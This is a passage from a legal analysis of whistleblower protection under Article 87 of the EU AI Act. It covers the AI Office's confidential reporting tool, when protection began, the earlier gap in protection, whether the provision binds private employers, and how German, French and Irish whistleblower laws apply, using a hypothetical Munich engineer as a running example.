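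Like the Directive's deadlines, these duties fall on member states and do not directly bind the Commission. EU data protection law does bind the Commission, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to keep the information it obtains confidential. However, neither contains the specific rules for whistleblowers in Article 16 of the Directive.

The AI Office has made promises to fill this gap. The European Commission says the Office is committed to a high standard of confidentiality and has documented internal procedures for protecting identities. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that the Office voluntarily accepted the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities. AIWI advised on drafting the policies but says it cannot verify how they work in practice. AIWI's and eucrim's accounts of the deadlines differ slightly.

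| | National authority under the Directive | AI Office by its own commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Access to reports | Authorised staff | Three dedicated staff receive them, according to AIWI |
| Sharing the reporter's identity | With explicit consent, or under the exception in Article 16 | With consent |
| Acknowledgement | Within seven days | Within seven days (AIWI) or seven working days (eucrim) |
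| Reports outside its remit | Must forward them within a reasonable time | Says within 14 working days whether it is competent (eucrim); refers other cases to national channels (AIWI) |
| Feedback | Within three months, or six in justified cases | Within three months, or six in exceptional cases |
| Penalties for revealing an identity | Required by Article 23 | None under the Directive |

A whistleblower whose name the AI Office revealed could complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor or the European Ombudsman, or sue the EU for damages in the General Court.

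The promise to ask for consent could conflict with the company's rights if the Commission tries to fine it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs these proceedings against providers of general-purpose models. Once the Commission has sent the company its preliminary findings, the company can request access to the file. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential information removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see every document unredacted, but they may not share the contents with the company.

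Articles 8 and 9 of the regulation, on access and confidentiality, make no exception for whistleblowers. Under Article 9(2), people who voluntarily supply documents for the proceedings "agree" that the Commission may grant this access. Marta's report could therefore reach the company's outside lawyers with her name on it, even if she never consented. The regulation is binding law, so it would prevail over the Office's policy if the two conflicted.

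The Commission may be able to avoid a conflict, because in exceptional circumstances it can withhold or redact a document, even from the outside lawyers, if the likely harm to the person who submitted it outweighs its importance to the defence. Marta could also argue that Article 9(2) does not apply to her, because she reported before any proceedings had opened. If the Commission wanted to disclose information that she considered confidential, Article 9(6) would give her a week to object (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026), but the Commission could still overrule her objection.

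Anonymity is therefore the more reliable safeguard, because the Office cannot disclose a name it does not have. The documents might still identify Marta. If only three engineers had access to the audit she attached, the company could probably work out who sent it.

### Reporters outside the EU

An engineer in California can use the AI Office's tool, but AIWI warns that she will not have EU protection against retaliation. She would depend on the Office's confidentiality and on American law. According to AIWI, she might qualify for protection under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which requires a separate procedure, if her information showed that the company had materially misled shareholders. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report certain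 dangers from AI, including security failures that could let others acquire the technology.

Many AI developers have staff on both sides of the Atlantic. Citizenship doesn't affect whether they are protected, but accounts differ on what does. AIWI says the Directive protects people whose contracts are governed by EU law. Koivula and Koch also say that EU law must govern the professional relationship, but they count two further groups as protected: people based in the EU under a non-EU contract, and people based elsewhere under an EU employment contract.

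The Directive has no rule on which country's law protects an employee whose work or contract involves more than one country. That depends on the national statute and on the EU's Rome I Regulation, which determines the law that governs a contract. Under Article 8 of Rome I, an employer and employee can choose the governing law, but the choice cannot deprive the employee of mandatory protections in the country where she habitually works. An engineer who works in Dublin under a contract governed by Californian law therefore keeps Ireland's whistleblower protection. She also keeps it if the company sends her to San Francisco for three months, because a temporary posting does not change her habitual workplace.

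An engineer who works permanently in San Francisco under an Irish contract has less certain protection than Koivula and Koch suggest. Irish law governs her contract, but she must also show that the Irish whistleblower statute covers work done abroad. Even if she wins in an Irish court, she may struggle to enforce the judgment if her employer's assets are all in the United States.

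## Since when does the protection apply, and does national law deliver it?

Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date of application set by Article 113 of the AI Act. Article 113 lists exceptions to that date, but Article 87, which is in Chapter IX, is not one of them. The only exception in that chapter is Article 78, on confidentiality, which has applied since 2 August 2025.

The Digital Omnibus changed neither Article 87 nor its start date. In Article 113, the adopted text changed only the exceptions. It postponed the high-risk rules and made the new bans on generating non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, rather than from the Omnibus's entry into force in July.

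Protection therefore began later than many of the duties. By August 2026, the original prohibitions had applied to companies for eighteen months, and the duties for new general-purpose models for a year.

### The tool's first eight months

When the AI Office opened its tool on 24 November 2025, the Commission warned users about this gap. Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes its statement that the Directive's protection against retaliation would "only extend" to reports about AI Act infringements from 2 August 2026. The Commission's FAQ, quoted by Creatives Unite, added that the law did not yet protect people whose employers retaliated against them for breaching a non-disclosure agreement by reporting. An engineer who sent the Office a confidential safety assessment in January 2026 therefore risked losing her job and being sued for breach of contract.

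The Commission could not remove that risk, because only the legislators could make Article 87 apply earlier. It could only control who learned the whistleblower's name, which is why eucrim calls confidentiality the primary safeguard of this period. In August 2026, the Commission was still promising confidentiality on its page about the tool without mentioning protection against retaliation, which had begun by then.

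The warning was accurate about Article 87 but too broad about the law as a whole, because Article 2(2) of the Directive lets member states extend protection to people who report on other subjects. Some national laws already covered reports of any breach of EU law.

### Arguments for earlier protection

Someone who reported during those eight months and lost her job before August 2026 needs a legal basis other than Article 87. Her safest argument is that the same conduct also broke a law already listed in the Directive's Annex. The Commission accepted this at the launch, naming product safety, consumer protection, personal data and information security. Article 2(7) and (9) of the AI Act also leave those laws in force.

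If a company had trained a chatbot on patients' messages without a lawful basis, an employee who reported this in January 2026 would have had information about a breach of data protection law, even if her report mentioned only the AI Act. Under Article 6(1) of the Directive, protection depends on whether the information fell within the Directive's scope, not on whether the reporter cited the right statute. A national data protection authority would have been a safer recipient than the AI Office, which does not enforce data protection law.

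This argument fails where an AI Act duty has no counterpart in the listed laws. A developer that skipped its evaluation for systemic risk might not have broken any other rule. Copyright is also not one of the Annex's ten areas, so someone who reported that a provider had no copyright policy could not rely on the argument.

AIWI goes further, claiming that the AI Act is itself a product safety law and that the Directive already covers product safety. There is some support for describing the Act this way. It uses the usual tools of EU product law, such as CE marks, conformity assessments and market surveillance, and Article 2(9) refers to "other" EU acts on consumer protection and product safety, as if the AI Act were one of them.

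But on product safety, the Directive covers only the laws listed in its Annex (Article 2(1)(a)), and the AI Act is not among them. AIWI's reading would also make Article 87 unnecessary, at least for AI systems, and make that article's later start date pointless. AIWI does not advise insiders to rely on the argument, and elsewhere in the same article it tells them that they will have no legal protection from retaliation in the EU until August 2026.

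Article 2(1)(c) of the Directive can cover breaches that fall outside the Annex. It applies to breaches "relating to the internal market", the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states, and does not refer to the Annex. It mentions competition, state aid and certain corporate tax rules, but the word "including" before competition and state aid suggests that other breaches can qualify. Improving the internal market is one of the AI Act's purposes under Article 1 of that Act.

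On the text alone, this argument is better than AIWI's, but it would cover too many laws. The EU adopts much of its business regulation to improve the internal market, including the product safety and financial laws in the Annex. If a breach of any such law qualified under Article 2(1)(c), the legislators would hardly have needed to list those laws one by one. The Commission's statement that protection would begin only in August 2026 also implies a narrower reading. A court would probably limit the clause to breaches that affect competition or free movement more directly, though the text does not define that limit.

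Even if both arguments fail, the reporter might still qualify if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive covered her report. She could point to AIWI's published view, but the employer could reply that the Commission had told the tool's users the opposite. Legal advice from the time that supported her reading would strengthen her case considerably.

### Reports made before 2 August 2026

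Suppose Marta, the Munich engineer who found the shared password, had reported it in March 2026 instead of September, and the company had dismissed her in October. Neither the AI Act nor the Directive has a transitional rule for this case.

Marta would argue that the law prohibits retaliation, and that the retaliation took place after Article 87 began to apply. EU courts normally apply a new rule immediately to the future effects of a situation that arose under the old one. The company would rely on Article 6(1)(a), which requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true "at the time of reporting" and that it "fell" within the Directive's scope. The phrase "at the time of reporting" is attached to the truth of the information, but the past tense of "fell" suggests that scope is also judged at that time. In March 2026 the Commission was telling users that AI Act breaches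 were outside the Directive's scope.

The wording slightly favours the company on the dismissal, although a court could reasonably decide for Marta. Her case is weaker on the non-disclosure agreement, because she would be asking the court to excuse a disclosure that breached her contract when she made it. That comes close to applying Article 87 retroactively. In either dispute, it would help her to argue that the weak password also broke data protection or network security law, because reports of such breaches were already protected in March.

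Anyone who reported early can improve their position by reporting again. Article 5(3) of the Directive defines a report as any oral or written communication of information on breaches, and the information need not be new. Article 11(4) lets member states allow their authorities to close repetitive reports that add nothing meaningful, once the earlier procedure has concluded. An employer would have only a weak argument that such a report is unprotected. Article 11(3), on minor breaches, expressly preserves the reporter's protection and Article 11(4) does not, but Article 6 sets the conditions for protection and does not require new information.

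Repeating the report does not undo the first disclosure. If Marta reported again in September and lost her job in October, the court would presume that the company was retaliating for the September report. The company could answer that it dismissed her for breaching her contract in March, when no rule excused the breach. That argument would be more convincing if the company had learned of the March disclosure only shortly before dismissing her than if it had known for months and done nothing.

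The date of the breach matters less than the date of the report, because Article 87 covers the reporting of infringements, which may be older. An employee who discovers in December 2026 that her company used a prohibited system throughout 2025 can report it with protection, even if the company has since stopped using it, because the prohibition has applied since February 2025.

### Using Article 87 against a private employer

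Even after 2 August 2026, the Directive alone does not give a dismissed employee a rule that she can enforce against her company. Article 29 addresses the Directive to the member states, and Article 19 requires those states to prohibit retaliation. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held since the 1980s that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), a woman who had signed up for an English course at Milan's central station wanted to cancel under a consumer directive that Italy had not transposed into national law. The Court held that she could not rely on the directive against the company that sold her the course. It reasoned that the EU can impose duties on individuals with immediate effect only where it has the power to adopt regulations.

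That reasoning may not apply to Article 87, because it is part of a regulation, and regulations can bind private companies directly. Article 87 states that the Directive "shall apply", and the Court accepted a similar reference in *Viamex Agrar* (2008). In that case, an EU regulation made export subsidies for live cattle conditional on compliance with a directive on animal transport, and exporters objected that a directive could not bind them. The Court held that a regulation can, in principle, make a directive's provisions applicable by referring to them expressly, as long as this respects legal certainty. But the dispute was between exporters and a customs authority over a subsidy, so the case does not settle whether an employee can use such a reference against her employer.

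Article 87 applies the Directive's provisions unchanged, and many of them are instructions to member states. Article 19 still requires member states to prohibit retaliation. Article 21(8) leaves compensation to national law, and Article 23 lets member states choose the penalties. A judge cannot work out from these provisions alone what a company owes a dismissed engineer.

Other provisions are precise enough for a judge to apply, such as the rules on non-disclosure agreements in Article 21(2) and on the burden of proof in Article 21(5). An employee could reasonably argue that Article 87 makes these two rules binding on her employer even without national legislation. The employer would reply that Article 21(1) presents them, too, as measures for member states to take. The employee has the better argument, but Article 87 probably does not give her a complete claim for reinstatement or damages.

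Other parts of EU law give the whistleblower some help. National courts must interpret national statutes in line with EU law as far as the wording allows, so a judge should resolve an ambiguity in her favour. If she works for a public body, such as a state university, she can rely on the Directive's precise provisions directly against it, because the rule that a directive cannot itself impose duties protects only private parties. As a last resort, she can seek damages from a member state that failed to give effect to the Directive, but she would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, and winning would not restore her job.

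### Germany's list of subjects

Marta's case would depend first on the German whistleblower statute, the Bundestag's *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2023), usually called the HinSchG. Section 2 lists the subjects on which people can report with protection:

- criminal offences;
- breaches punishable by an administrative fine, if the rule protects life, health or workers' rights;
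- other breaches of German law or directly applicable EU law in specified fields, including product safety and conformity, data protection and IT security.

The list needs regular updates. In December 2025, for example, a cybersecurity law changed a reference in the entry on IT security, according to Forum Verlag's *Aktuelle Gesetzesänderungen* (2025).

Germany published its law implementing the AI Act on 28 July 2026, five days before Article 87 began to apply. The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, the central office for complaints about AI Act infringements (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). It also allows fines for certain breaches, such as failing to give an authority information required by Article 21 of the AI Act. Articles 2 to 4 of the law adapt existing statutes to the AI Act. The committee's summary in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses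 für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) refers to these only as the relevant statutes. Marta's lawyer should therefore first check whether they include the HinSchG, since an express reference to the AI Act in section 2 of that law would settle the matter.

Without one, Marta would have to fit her report under an existing entry. She could say that stolen model weights might endanger lives and that the AI Act punishes poor security with fines. But the Commission imposes those fines on model providers, and a German court might count only fines under German law.

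The entry on product safety and conformity is more promising. AIWI's argument is stronger here than under the Directive, because the German entry describes a field of law and does not depend on the Directive's Annex. The company could object that a general-purpose model is not a product in the ordinary sense. But the entry is broad enough to include the AI Act, and the court's duty to interpret German law in line with Article 87 should lead it to side with Marta.

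If Marta still failed, she could fall back on general employment law and freedom of expression. The German parliament's research service begins its history of whistleblower protection with *Heinisch v. Germany*, a European Court of Human Rights judgment of 21 July 2011 (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026). A Berlin nurse had lost her job after filing a criminal complaint about understaffing at a care home, and the court found that Germany had violated her freedom of expression. A German labour court would have to weigh Marta's freedom of expression in the same way, but she would not have the HinSchG's presumption that the company dismissed her for reporting.

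### General clauses in France and Ireland

France avoids most of these difficulties. Its main whistleblower law, known as Sapin II and amended in 2022 to transpose the Directive, protects people who report a crime, a threat to the public interest or a violation of EU law. The AI Act is EU law, so Sapin II already covered breaches of it before August 2026, and the French parliament did not need to add the Act to a list. But French law also requires whistleblowers to act in good faith and without direct financial reward, which Article 6 of the Directive does not.

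Before August 2026, a whistleblower's protection in France could depend on who received the report. Sapin II allows reports to EU institutions that are competent to receive information on breaches within the Directive's scope. An employee in Paris who reported a prohibited AI practice to the AI Office in March 2026 could therefore face an argument that she had used the wrong channel. She would have been safer writing to the Défenseur des droits, the independent French authority that receives such reports and directs them to the right body. Since August 2026, Article 87 has brought AI Act breaches within the Directive's scope, so that argument no longer works for reports within the Office's remit.

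Ireland combines the two methods. Its Protected Disclosures Act refers to the EU laws covered by the Directive, but it also protects workers who report a breach of a legal obligation, other than one under their own contract. That clause covers breaches of the AI Act even if nobody updates the references to EU law. Finding the right Irish regulator may be harder. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, before the AI Office opened its tool, Ireland had not yet designated a body to receive reports about AI. They recommend the Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, which accepts reports and can help people check beforehand whether a disclosure would qualify.

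### Reviews of the national laws

The Commission reviewed the national laws in a report of 3 July 2024. According to its *Protection for whistleblowers*, it found that every member state had transposed the Directive's main provisions, but that some laws fell short on material scope, the conditions for protection, exemptions from liability and penalties. A defect in the scope could exclude an AI whistleblower's report, and a defect in the exemptions from liability could expose her to a claim under her non-disclosure agreement.

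The report also criticised the states for transposing the Directive very late. Poland's parliament adopted its law in June 2024, two and a half years after the deadline. The Court of Justice had already ordered Poland that April to pay €7 million, plus €40,000 for each further day of delay. In March 2025 it imposed penalties on five more states, including €34 million for Germany and €2.3 million for the Czech Republic. The Court ruled on the missed deadlines and did not decide whether the laws the states eventually passed protect whistleblowers adequately. The money went to the EU budget, so it did not compensate people who had lost their jobs in the meantime.

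These proceedings also did not test how national laws treat the AI Act. Koivula and Koch wrote that member states had not yet added the Act to their whistleblower laws and that some would probably do so only after August 2026. Article 87 sets no separate deadline for this.

A broader review is overdue. Article 27(3) of the Directive required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on the effects of the national laws and to consider extending the Directive to further EU acts. In August 2026 its whistleblower protection page still listed no evaluation later than the 2024 report. The Commission could use the overdue review to propose adding the AI Act to the Annex, and so prompt national parliaments to update their own lists.
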